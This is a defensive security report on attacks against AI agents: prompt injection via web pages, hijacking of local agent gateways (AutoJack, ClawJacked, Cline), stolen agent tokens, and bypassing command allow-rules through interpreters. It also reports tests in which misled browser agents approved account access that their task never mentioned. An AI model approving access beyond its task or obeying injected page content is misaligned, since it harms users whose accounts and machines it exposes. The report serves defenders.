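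A web address can carry private information to whoever runs the site, so Chrome allows only known, public addresses when the model writes them. A version of the critic also checks new origins before the agent visits them.

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version Google released tracked only the origins where the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks. That version could restrict where a misled agent clicked and typed, but it did not yet enforce the separate limit on what the agent could read.

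A classifier runs alongside the planning model and checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection. It blocks any action that is based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker acknowledges that it cannot catch everything.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm some actions. It asks before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and ask for permission or let the user finish the step. This is less reliable than checking a site against a list, which software can do every time, because recognising that a click will send a message or spend money requires a judgment that may be wrong.

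Google tests these defences with automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Parker says the success rate of these attacks guides the team's work but does not publish it, so the account does not show how often the defences fail.

### What an outside agent does without

These protections do not cover an outside agent that connects through CDP. The User Alignment Critic compares the plans of Chrome's own agent with the user's request. An outside agent plans in another program and sends Chrome only the resulting commands, so Chrome has no request to compare them with. The origin limits, the injection classifier and the confirmations also apply only to the built-in agent, so an outside agent with an approved connection can open a bank's website or send a message without triggering Google's confirmation step. The outside agent's harness may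 have similar safeguards, but their quality varies and Chrome does not enforce them.

Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reported on 24 November that Chromium engineers had proposed permissions for outside agents. It quotes Google as saying that many agents use low-level protocols or test configurations that give them unrestricted access without user oversight.

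The proposal would add "restricted sessions" to WebDriver BiDi, the automation protocol that Firefox's Remote Agent uses. An agent would start with only default permissions and request any others it needed. An access list would specify which origins it could visit, which commands it could send and which browser events it could receive, in general or for particular tabs. The browser could show which tabs an agent was operating and let the user withdraw a permission, pause the session or stop the agent. Instead of making a single decision about a whole profile, as with auto-connect, the user could grant access that more closely fits the task.

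The work is at an early stage, but the engineers intend it to function across different browsers. According to Europa Press, if the user lets an agent click on a page, the permission system cannot by itself distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data. Google's built-in agent tries to address this problem with confirmations. Because the proposal concerns WebDriver BiDi, its restrictions would not apply to agents that continue to connect through CDP.

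## Who can reach an agent's local control service?

An agent's control service runs outside the browser and also accepts instructions, so limits on what the agent may do in a browser do not protect the service. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes one such service, OpenClaw's gateway, which manages conversations with the model, stores settings and the keys to other services, and passes commands to "nodes", the phones and computers the user has paired with it. Anyone who can give the gateway instructions can therefore use the agent and everything connected to it.

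### Why developers trusted loopback

Other machines cannot connect to a service on the loopback address, so many developers concluded that anything that did connect must be a program the user had chosen to run. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) notes that this assumption made sense for OpenClaw's intended use, because its command-line tool, Mac app and web dashboard all connect from the same computer. Trusting local connections also spares the user from logging in each time two parts of one product communicate.

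The assumption fails because a browser is a local program that runs code written by strangers. A service that checks only the network address cannot distinguish a web page's script from the user's command-line tool.

The browser's same-origin policy normally stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. It also applies to an ordinary web server on the user's computer. A server can relax the policy through Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), by listing in its response the origins that may read that response.

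These rules do not cover WebSockets. The browser sends the page's origin to the server, which can accept or reject the connection. If the server accepts, the script can send and read messages. Layani (2026) points out in *Hijacking the Agent* that, under the WebSocket standard, servers should check the origin. A developer who never expected a web page to connect may not have written the check.

Browser makers have begun to close this gap. Luz found in February 2026 that a page in Chrome, Edge or most Firefox set-ups could open a WebSocket to loopback without the user noticing. Chrome's permission prompt for pages that contact local addresses did not yet cover WebSockets. Firefox's prompt covered them, but it was on by default only for people who used strict tracking protection. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSocket connections from secure pages, even to loopback.

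Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2025) proposed extending Chrome's prompt to WebSockets, and Chrome 147 did so in April 2026. The change also affects Edge, Brave and Opera, according to Visualware, whose network-testing software uses WebSocket connections. The prompt asks whether a site may "access other apps and services on this device", according to QZ Tray, another program that web pages connect to.

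The prompt makes a silent attack much harder, but it does not show which service the page is trying to reach. Someone who lets a site use one local program may also be letting it contact an agent's gateway. The prompt also does not identify the caller to the service, so the service still needs its own checks.

### AutoJack

AutoGen Studio is a graphical tool for prototyping with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. A development version included a local service that connected agents to MCP servers and could start those servers as programs on the developer's computer. In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, a chain of three weaknesses that let a web page use this service to start a program chosen by the attacker.

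Microsoft's researchers tested the chain with a small agent that summarised web pages, running on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. When they gave the agent the address of a page they had prepared, its browser loaded the page and a script there connected to the MCP service. Within seconds, the Windows calculator opened under the developer's account. The agent only had to open the page, as the user had asked, for the attack to work without the model obeying any hidden instruction there. An attacker could also use prompt injection to send an agent to such a page.

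The MCP service accepted requests only from local origins. Microsoft says the hostile page passed this check because the agent's browser was running on the same machine. This is hard to reconcile with how browsers normally work, since they report the site a page came from, wherever the browser is running. Microsoft says a person's browser would have done so and been blocked, but does not explain why the agent's browser behaved differently. Even a check that worked perfectly on web pages would not have been enough, because some agents fetch pages or run code with ordinary programs, which need not report the true origin.

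AutoGen Studio's MCP service did not authenticate its callers. The application supports several login methods, and a shared layer of code enforces whichever one the developer chooses. That layer skipped the MCP service because its designers expected the service to do its own check, but nobody had written one. Turning on authentication would have protected other parts of the application but not the MCP service.

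The remaining weakness was that the caller could choose which program to run. Starting an MCP server often means starting a program, but the service took the program's name and options from the connection request without checking them against a list of approved servers.

The maintainers fixed the authentication gap by sending MCP requests through the normal login check. The service also no longer reads program details from the connection request. A separate step stores them on the server under a random identifier, and the service refuses connections with an unrecognised identifier. Microsoft reports no change to the origin check and no list of approved programs, although it recommends such a list to people who build on AutoGen. The login check still depends on the developer, because AutoGen Studio can run with authentication turned off.

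The affected code was never in the published package. Microsoft checked the current release on the Python Package Index, where most users get the software, and found no MCP service in it. The flaw exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main source branch after the feature was added and before the fix. AutoJack is therefore evidence that this design mistake can easily occur, but not that it harmed AutoGen's users.

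Microsoft calls the browsing agent a confused deputy. It advises developers to run the agent's browser under a different account from their own, or in a container or virtual machine, and to require authentication for any sensitive service on loopback.

### ClawJacked, Cline and the browser relay

AutoJack needed an agent to open the page. In three other cases from 2026, the user's own browsing was enough.

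In February, Oasis Security disclosed the OpenClaw flaw that became known as ClawJacked. It affected gateways that used a password and combined three kinds of misplaced trust. The gateway checked origins only for clients that identified themselves as its dashboard or web chat. For loopback connections, it did not limit password guesses, and it approved new devices without asking the user.

In Luz's laboratory test, a browser script guessed more than 300 passwords a second. At that speed, it could try a list of 100 common passwords in less than a second and a list of 100,000 in about five minutes. After guessing the password, the researchers connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the user's agent. Oasis Security compared this to a compromise of the whole workstation, since an attacker could ask the agent to search private messages or run commands on paired devices.

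Oasis Security wrote that "any website" could take over an agent in this way. OpenClaw called the flaw "serious, but conditional" in its own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026). The attack worked only if the user visited a malicious page and the attacker could guess the password in a feasible time. Guessing posed no practical risk to a gateway protected by a long random token. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours. The fix extended the origin check to other browser-based clients, limited their guesses even on loopback, and ended their silent approval.

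Some later accounts confuse ClawJacked with another OpenClaw flaw. In *ASTELD*, for example, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) label it CVE-2026-25253, the identifier for a separate flaw that exposed the gateway's access token.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, has a kanban server that runs a task board in the user's browser. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) reported in May that the server checked neither the origin of requests nor any token. A web page could read project details and conversations with the agent, type instructions into the agent's terminal while a task was running, or stop the task. By default, the agent could run commands without asking the user each time, so an attacker's instructions would not have triggered an approval prompt.

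Layani says version 0.1.66 of the kanban package fixed the flaw with an origin check and a token, but OSV's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), a vulnerability record published on 1 June, says no public patch was available. The record gives version numbers for Cline rather than the kanban package, which may explain the disagreement.

Another Cline server had much the same fault. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026), published in July, the Cline Hub dashboard did not check the origin of WebSocket connections. When it ran on loopback, it also required no secret unless someone had set one. Cline fixed this in version 3.0.30.

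OpenClaw's browser relay carried Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) messages between the agent and a Chrome extension. According to the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-MR32-VWC2-5J6H* (2026), the relay checked only that the caller was connecting from the same machine (loopback). If the user had the extension installed and active, a malicious page could therefore have used the relay to read cookies from other tabs and run scripts in them. CDP has no authentication of its own, and Chrome's debugging port already rejected connections from web pages, so the relay gave pages access that Chrome had blocked.

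| Flaw | Wrong assumption | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJack | A local origin was enough, and the MCP service authenticated its own callers | A page that an agent opened could start programs as the developer | Normal login check; program details held on the server |
| ClawJacked | Callers on loopback were the user's own tools | A page could guess a weak password and take over the agent | Origin checks and guess limits for browser clients; no silent pairing of unfamiliar ones |
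| Cline kanban server | Only Cline's own interface would connect | A page could read project data and instruct the agent | Origin check and token |
| OpenClaw browser relay | A caller on loopback could be trusted with CDP | A page could read cookies and run scripts in other tabs | Secret for each installation; only the extension's origin accepted |

In an interview for TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani said the Cline attack was "built from old parts". Security researchers had known for years about WebSocket hijacking and unauthenticated local services. Layani thought the new element was the power of the program at the other end of the connection.

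Failures of this kind are also common in OpenClaw's record. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 35.3% of reported OpenClaw problems as failures of authentication, authorisation and privilege management, about twice the share of injection-related weaknesses. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) attributes 121 of 470 advisories to the gateway's WebSocket interface, more than to any other component.

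### Gateways on the public internet

OpenClaw listens on loopback by default, but many people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, which Cruz wrote for the security firm Bitsight, describes users who rented a cloud server and set the gateway to listen on all the server's network addresses. Others kept the gateway on loopback behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them to the gateway.

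Published counts of exposed instances range from about 900 to more than 500,000, largely because they measure different things. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January 2026 by searching its internet scans for control pages with Clawdbot or Moltbot, the project's earlier names, in the title. The search did not include pages titled OpenClaw, a name the project had just adopted. Cruz scanned the default port daily from 27 January to 8 February and found a cumulative total of more than 30,000 distinct instances, including servers that were online for only part of that period.

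Many of the larger figures come from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's count of 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control panels. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. These figures are compatible if some addresses hosted several instances. Both articles said that 12,812 instances were vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run programs on the machine.

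SecurityScorecard also published the count on a live dashboard, so the number changed over time. Penligent, another security company, cites 42,900 addresses from the same research and notes that the data refreshed every 15 minutes. Penligent also lists later press reports of 135,000 and then more than 220,000 instances.

An article on longform.social compared the 135,000 figure with a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March and calculated a fall of about 53%. The two companies used different methods, so the true change is uncertain. In the same period VentureBeat reported about 500,000 instances, a number that Claw Times traces to a live check of Censys data during an interview. That is nearly eight times the other Censys count, probably because the searches looked for different things.

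Censys found that most of the reachable instances it saw still required a token, so they were not necessarily open to attack. An early university alert, HKU's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, put the number without authentication at just over 900. According to Cruz, the first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without authentication, but many people were still installing older versions. Requiring a token did not guarantee safety either, because Cruz found that the software accepted a single letter as one.

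Estimates of how many instances were vulnerable also rest on inference. Strobes reasoned that 78% of exposed instances were probably running unpatched versions because their control panels still carried one of the old names. An old name suggests old software, but it does not establish that an attack would work, which can also depend on the settings and on whether the user opens a malicious page. Li and colleagues give both counts for late March, with more than 500,000 instances reachable and more than 15,000 exploitable. On those figures, about 3% of the reachable instances were known to be exploitable.

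Attackers search for these gateways. Cruz quotes someone who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and tried to get past the gateway's authentication. Other agent software is similarly exposed. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) summarises a May scan that found 12,520 servers accepting connections without credentials.

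Internet scans cannot detect a gateway that listens only on loopback. ClawJacked worked against those gateways, so a company that finds none of its machines in a scan could still have been vulnerable to it.

### What a local service needs to check

A control service should authenticate every caller, including those on loopback. A long random token is safer than a human-chosen password, and Layani recommends a separate, short-lived token for each local service. Requiring a token keeps out web pages and unrelated programs, but not a misled agent that holds the token. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly says developers are still working out what the same-origin policy should look like for agents.

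Whenever a request carries an origin, the service should also check that origin against a short list and refuse the request if it isn't listed. This check has to apply whatever type of client the caller claims to be. OpenClaw lets users choose the permitted origins for its dashboard and warns them not to allow all origins except in tightly controlled local tests.

Limits on failed logins should apply to local callers too. OpenClaw now counts failed logins from web pages separately for each origin, so a malicious site cannot lock the user out of the dashboard with wrong guesses. Its documentation still describes a general exemption for loopback connections, which can remain on for callers other than web pages. On a shared computer, this could let one user's programs guess another user's password with no limit on failed attempts.

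When a new device asks to connect, the user should have to approve it. A local address is a weak reason to skip this step. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817* describes a later flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.22, which approved some devices automatically if the connection appeared to be local. An attacker already on the network could fake that appearance and receive an administrator token for the new device. That token kept working after the owner replaced the gateway's shared token, so someone who suspects an intrusion needs to review the paired devices as well as change the shared token.

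A reverse proxy on the same machine as the gateway can make every visitor look local, because the gateway receives the connection from loopback even when the request came from another country. The proxy can pass on the visitor's real address in a header, but a visitor can also send a false header. OpenClaw tells users to list the proxies they trust and to make each one overwrite any forwarding header it receives. If such headers arrive from an address that is not on the list, the gateway does not treat the connection as local, and rejects it if authentication is turned off.

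## What can be done with an agent's access token?

A control service that requires a token cannot distinguish the token's owner from anyone else who has a copy. OpenClaw treats every caller who presents the gateway token as a trusted operator, so a thief who can reach the gateway can instruct the agent and use its tools. The same setup usually also holds credentials for the agent's language model, its chat apps, and the services it uses for its owner.

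### The secrets in an agent setup

Some of these secrets are API keys, strings that a program sends with each request so that a company knows which account to charge. Others come from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to part of an account without sharing the password. After the user agrees on a consent screen, the service issues an access token, which normally expires. The service often also issues a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens.

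| Secret | What it gives the holder | What may limit a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | Control of the agent, its tools and its settings | The thief must be able to reach the gateway |
| Device key | The ability to pose as a device the user has already paired | The owner can remove the device |
| Model API key | Use of a language model at the owner's expense | Spending caps and lists of permitted network addresses |
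| Chat-service token | The ability to read and send messages as the agent's bot or linked account | The permissions the chat service gave that account |
| OAuth access token | The parts of an account that the user agreed to share | Its scope and expiry date |
| OAuth refresh token | New access tokens after the old ones expire | The service can revoke it |
| Browser session cookie | A signed-in account, without the password or second factor | Its expiry date, or a link to one device |

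Stolen model keys are easy to sell, because a buyer can run a model on someone else's account. Okta, a company that sells login software, cites three recent cases of AI theft. One organisation lost nearly $1 million, a software architect received an unexpected bill for $25,000, and a stolen API key cost an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits.

The settings for MCP servers can hold keys to systems unrelated to AI. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* says a stolen MCP configuration may give access to systems including source code, ticketing systems, databases and cloud services. Stolen settings do not always give access, because some connections use short-lived credentials or ask the user to log in. Rubín also warns about saved conversations, where people may have pasted passwords or unpublished code while asking for help. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on disk, where any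 program that can read the user's files can read them.

An agent can also create new access by approving a request on a consent screen. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, October 2026) reports that misled browser agents authorised access that their task had not mentioned in all 73 runs without a defence, and in 7 of 10 runs with a written policy against doing so. When the service checked each request against the user's task, it rejected the unauthorised request in all 70 runs.

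### Copied tokens and device-bound credentials

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. Google counts login cookies as bearer tokens because websites accept them without further proof. The gateway token and most API keys work the same way. A device-bound credential adds a secret that stays on one machine, and the service requires proof that the client has this secret before it grants or renews access.

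*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes Chrome's version, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). When someone logs in to a site that supports DBSC, Chrome creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It sends the public key to the site and keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware, which does not let the key out. The site issues short-lived cookies, and to get new ones, Chrome has to prove that it still holds the private key. Malware can copy the current cookie to another computer, but the copy soon expires and the thief cannot renew it.

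Ackerman and colleagues argue that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies. App-Bound Encryption makes the cookies harder to read, and DBSC makes them less useful once stolen.

DBSC became publicly available in April 2026 with Chrome 146 on Windows, and Google plans to add macOS support. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), Chrome on Windows has used it by default for Google accounts since late May. Other websites must add support on their own servers, so a user's Google account may have this protection while their employer's dashboard does not. Single sign-on is another gap, because Google is still working on a way to keep the session bound to the device when a user logs in to one service through another.

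Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft where DBSC was in use, but they give no figure.

DBSC does not prevent misuse on the machine itself. When Google announced DBSC in *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* (2024), it expected DBSC to force attackers to act on the victim's device, where security software has a better chance of catching them. An AI agent already acts on the user's device, so if a malicious page misleads an agent in a signed-in browser, Chrome renews the cookies as usual and the website receives valid requests from the right computer. Gomez found that malware that takes over the running browser benefits in the same way.

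DBSC also covers only browser logins. For OAuth tokens, Okta recommends a similar method called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, which ties an access token to a key held by the program that requested it. A model API key in a settings file usually has neither protection.

### How a link could expose OpenClaw's gateway token

OpenClaw's browser dashboard stores the gateway token so that users don't have to enter it each time. Until late January 2026, the dashboard also accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it. According to the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-25253, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the dashboard connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, without checking it, and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore obtain the token from a user who clicked a malicious link or visited a malicious site.

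These features each saved the user a little effort, but together they let whoever wrote the link decide where the token went. A long random token would have resisted the guessing in ClawJacked, but it gave no protection here because the dashboard sent the whole token to the attacker.

Gateways that listened only on loopback were also vulnerable because the user's browser made the outgoing connection that revealed the token. According to the advisory, the browser then acted as a bridge to the local gateway. The attacker could use the token to run programs on the gateway's machine.

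The advisory rates the flaw's severity as high, at 8.8 out of 10. The attacker needed no account on the gateway but did need the user to open a link or page. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), all versions before 2026.1.29 were vulnerable. Since that version, the dashboard has asked the user to confirm a new gateway address. This stops the automatic leak, but a user who confirms an address without reading it could still send the token to a stranger.

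The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (4 February 2026) said researchers had demonstrated that an attacker could take over the gateway within milliseconds of the victim opening a malicious link. It reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. The university advised anyone who had visited untrusted sites while running a vulnerable version to replace their tokens and other credentials.

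The stolen token also allowed changes to the gateway's safety settings, including its sandbox and tool rules. A credential for using an agent should not allow changes to the agent's safeguards. Someone who messages their agent from a phone does not need to switch off its sandbox from there, and if the phone's token leaks, the sandbox should still limit what the thief can do. A service could require a separate credential to change its safeguards, which the owner would need only occasionally and could keep somewhere safer.

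OpenClaw has applied part of this principle to the agent itself. The agent's tool for editing gateway settings blocks changes to whether commands need approval, and by default the agent can change only a few settings, such as prompts and the model. These limits do not apply to a person with operator access, whom OpenClaw describes as trusted throughout the gateway. It recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust one another.

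OpenClaw does have narrower permissions for connected programs. One lets a program write to the agent, and another lets it answer approval prompts. But in versions before 2026.2.2, a separate flaw, CVE-2026-28473, let a program with only the write permission approve or deny pending commands, according to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database. The gateway checked for the approval permission when a program made the request directly, but when the same request arrived as a chat command, the gateway skipped the check and passed the request to an internal component with higher privileges. This is another confused deputy problem. To prevent it, a service has to check permission on every route to an action.

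The first version of the database record rated the flaw as if an attacker needed no privileges. VulnCheck, the company that supplied the record, corrected the rating a day later.

### Malware that collects agent credentials

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords, cookies and other valuable files from a computer and send them to criminals. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that one had stolen a user's OpenClaw files. These included the gateway token, the private key of the user's device, and the files where the agent kept its instructions and memories. Alon Gal, the company's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which has been active since 2018. The malware had no special function for OpenClaw and found the files in a broad search for certain file types and folder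 names.

The thief could use the gateway token remotely only if the gateway was reachable from outside. The device key could let the thief sign messages as the victim's device. OpenClaw used a key pair to identify the device, much as DBSC does, but kept the private key in an ordinary file, so malware could copy it. Hudson Rock documented the theft but did not report that anyone had used the stolen files.

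The company predicted that malware developers would soon write dedicated modules for agent data. On 10 August, Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) described one that collects data from eight tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. In October, Coker's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reported that another infostealer had begun to take agent tokens and settings. The security company Symantec analysed it and found that earlier versions had not taken AI files. Symantec warned that a thief could use the tokens to act as the developer and might also reach code repositories and cloud services connected to the account.

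Many infostealers collect files from a list that their operators send them, according to Rubín, who leads a threat research team at the security company Gen. Agents often keep their data in predictable places, sometimes as plain text, so an operator may only need to add a folder to the list to target an agent. Malware already on victims' computers can then start collecting the agent's files.

The number of people affected is hard to estimate. Over three months, tens of thousands of Windows users of Gen's software had detections of two infostealers that target agent data. Rubín notes that these are detections rather than successful infections, and that the figures for the two infostealers may overlap.

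Okta analysed data stolen by criminals from 5,871 infected machines and released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data included 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services, which came from 404 machines, about 7% of those infected. Of those tokens, 164 had not yet expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI services.

Okta says that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this is true only if Google's tokens are counted. Google's tokens came from 4,144 machines and cover every Google service, so many may belong to people who only use Gmail. The Anthropic figure is a better guide to AI accounts, although it doesn't show how many of the account holders ran agents. Some unexpired tokens may also no longer work, because providers can cancel a token before it expires.

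Anthropic warned that thieves were using stolen session cookies to enter Claude accounts and consume the owners' paid usage, according to *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026).

### Storing and replacing tokens

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. Okta found many login tokens in the stolen data with lifetimes of a few minutes to an hour. But programs often obtain such tokens with a longer-lived refresh token, so a thief who takes both can keep renewing access. Okta therefore advises keeping the refresh token in the operating system's keychain or a password manager.

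A narrow scope limits what someone can do with a token while it still works. It also helps when a malicious page misleads the agent, whereas device binding does not help in that case. An agent that only checks a calendar, for example, should have a token that cannot send email. Rubín recommends separate credentials for personal, development and production work, so that a mistake or theft in one does not expose the others. Model keys rarely need unlimited spending, and a cap limits the bill if one is stolen.

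Tokens should stay out of links, because browsers save links in their history and people copy them into messages. According to Vulners' *GHSA-RCHV-X836-W7XP*, OpenClaw's Mac app used to put the gateway token and password in the link that opened the dashboard. OpenClaw has since fixed this.

OpenClaw tells users to keep secrets out of prompts and supply them through configuration files or environment variables, but Okta advises against storing plain-text keys in either. OpenClaw's advice helps keep a key out of the text sent to the model and the saved conversation, but malware running as the user may still find it.

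The operating system's credential store is usually safer than a plain file, but Rubín warns that encryption may not help if the key is stored with the data, or if the application unlocks the data for any program the user runs. Developers can reduce the risk further by storing fewer secrets and keeping login details separate from conversation history.

File permissions mainly protect against other users of the same computer. OpenClaw recommends making its folder accessible only to the owner's account, and its security audit can tighten loose permissions. An infostealer running under that account can still read the folder. The agent can too, so OpenClaw also advises keeping secrets outside the agent's file access.

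After a suspected theft, the owner should replace every exposed secret, because removing the malware does not disable the stolen copies. Rubín recommends doing this from a clean device, where the malware cannot capture the replacements. Besides changing browser passwords, the owner needs to end sessions with AI services, replace model and MCP keys, and review connected applications. The review can reveal access that a misled agent approved on a consent screen. That access may continue even after the owner has changed every password and key.

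OpenClaw's checklist for the gateway token is to set a new secret, restart the gateway, update any remote programs that connect to it, and then confirm that the old secret no longer works.

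## Can a rule about a command's text decide whether it is safe?

Replacing a stolen token shuts out the thief, but the agent keeps all the access its owner gave it. To control how the agent uses that access, most harnesses start with rules about commands. The harness compares each command's text with a list of stored patterns, then runs the command, asks the user or refuses. This check is fast and always gives the same answer for the same text, but the text often does not determine what the command will do.

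### Allow, ask and deny rules

Besides allow-rules, Claude Code has ask-rules, which make the harness prompt the user, and deny-rules, which block the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny-rules first, then ask-rules, then allow-rules, and applies the first match. So a narrow rule cannot make an exception to a stricter one. For example, if a company denies every command for its cloud provider, a programmer's allow-rule for one harmless command has no effect.

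A rule can specify one exact command or use an asterisk to stand for any text. Many rules come from approval prompts. When a user answers "don't ask again" to a prompt for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow-rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. Claude Code also normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder's contents, without asking.

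OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar system for Codex, in which a rule lists the words a command must begin with. A rule's decision can be allow, prompt or forbidden, and Codex applies the strictest one that matches. Rule writers can add examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex tests the rules against them when it loads the file. An allow-rule removes the prompt and also lets the command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own policy of allowing common harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes, and blocking or reviewing specific dangerous ones.

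A harness also needs a default for commands that no rule covers. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, analyses the structure of every shell command, but it allows nearly everything inside the project folder by default, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven systems. Unless the user adds stricter rules, the analysis mainly helps to detect commands that reach outside the project.

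### Why shell commands are hard to judge

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. Before it starts them, it may rewrite the command's text, for example by replacing an asterisk with the names of matching files or a variable with its stored value. The effect of a command to delete every file ending in ".tmp" therefore depends on the folder where it runs and what that folder contains at the time.

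A shell can also run several commands from one line. If a harness checked only the first, an allow-rule for a harmless command would let anything follow it. Claude Code therefore splits the line and requires permission for each part. Codex does the same for simple chains, but when a line uses more advanced features, such as variables or wildcards, Codex treats it as one unit and does not apply rules for the individual programs inside it. Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully analyse a command. Both designs cause some unnecessary prompts.

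Anthropic warns that a deny-rule or ask-rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also describes rules that restrict a command's arguments as fragile. For example, a rule meant to cover downloads from one website can miss an ordinary download from that site if the command's options come in a different order.

Careful splitting does not help with interpreters such as Python, which are programs that run code given to them. Suppose a user allows every command that begins with "python" so that the agent can process some data, but has not allowed it to open the calculator. The agent can write a Python file that opens the calculator and then run it. The harness allows the command because it begins with "python", and the calculator opens. Because Python can start any program that the user can start, allowing every Python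 command in effect allows the agent to run all of those programs.

Some development tools create the same problem because they run whatever command follows their name. Even a rule that allows only a project's test command permits whatever the tests do, and a coding agent can normally edit the tests.

Rules about files have a similar limit. Claude Code applies them to its own file tools and to common shell commands that name a file, but not to a Python script that opens the file. Course slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns for commands as "guardrails against accidents, not security against a determined subprocess" (a subprocess is a program that another program starts).

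In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about flaws in shell-command approval. Li also found that all eight coding agents tested pass the approved text to a shell that interprets it again.

### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University studied 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the component at fault and by the attack technique, and compared the code before and after selected repairs to find out what had gone wrong.

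| Component | Its job | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives requests and passes them on | 121 |
| Channel input | Accepts messages from chat services | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's decisions into actions | 69 |
| Container boundary | Confines the agent's tools | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Adds extensions, often from third parties | 28 |
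| Four other components | Various | 17 |

In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, 46 concerned the command policy, more than any other component. By April that number had risen, but the command policy's share of the total had fallen from 24% to 16%. The counts partly reflect where security researchers chose to look, and one design mistake can produce many advisories, so a higher count does not necessarily mean a component is more dangerous.

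The researchers argue that the command-policy flaws, which developers had repaired one at a time, all came from the mistaken assumption that software could identify a command by analysing its wording. Judging a command correctly also requires knowing how the shell will interpret the text, which program will run and which options will take effect.

A since-patched flaw in OpenClaw, summarised in GitLab's advisory database, illustrates the problem. OpenClaw treated a short list of programs as safe because they were supposed to process only text passed to them, without opening files. But it checked each command before the shell expanded it. The expanded command could refer to files on the computer, so a supposedly safe program could read private data.

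Some of the channel-input flaws had a similar cause. The software trusted labels that did not reliably identify people, as it had with programs. OpenClaw lets its owner list the people who may send the agent instructions. In 13 advisories, it recognised those people by details that users can change, such as display names or usernames. The repairs the researchers examined used permanent account identifiers instead.

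For the command policy, the researchers recommend interpreting commands as the shell would and refusing those that the software cannot analyse. Another option is to start an allowed program directly, with a fixed list of arguments and no shell. This prevents a shell from changing the command's meaning after the check, but the agent loses conveniences such as joining commands on one line. Interpreters would still be a problem, because Python can run any code whether or not a shell starts it.

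### The rules people write

Broad permissions for interpreters are common. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. It said that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it called "essentially equivalent in practice".

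Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had made a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who had made a rule had effectively allowed every command. In the second, about a quarter of all users had. Either way, many people had given the agent much more freedom than a rule about "python" might suggest.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments such as containers, but it does not report how many of these sessions ran in one. The figure counts sessions, not users, so a small group of heavy users could account for many of them. 62% of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who turned off nearly all checks with people who approved one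 routine command.

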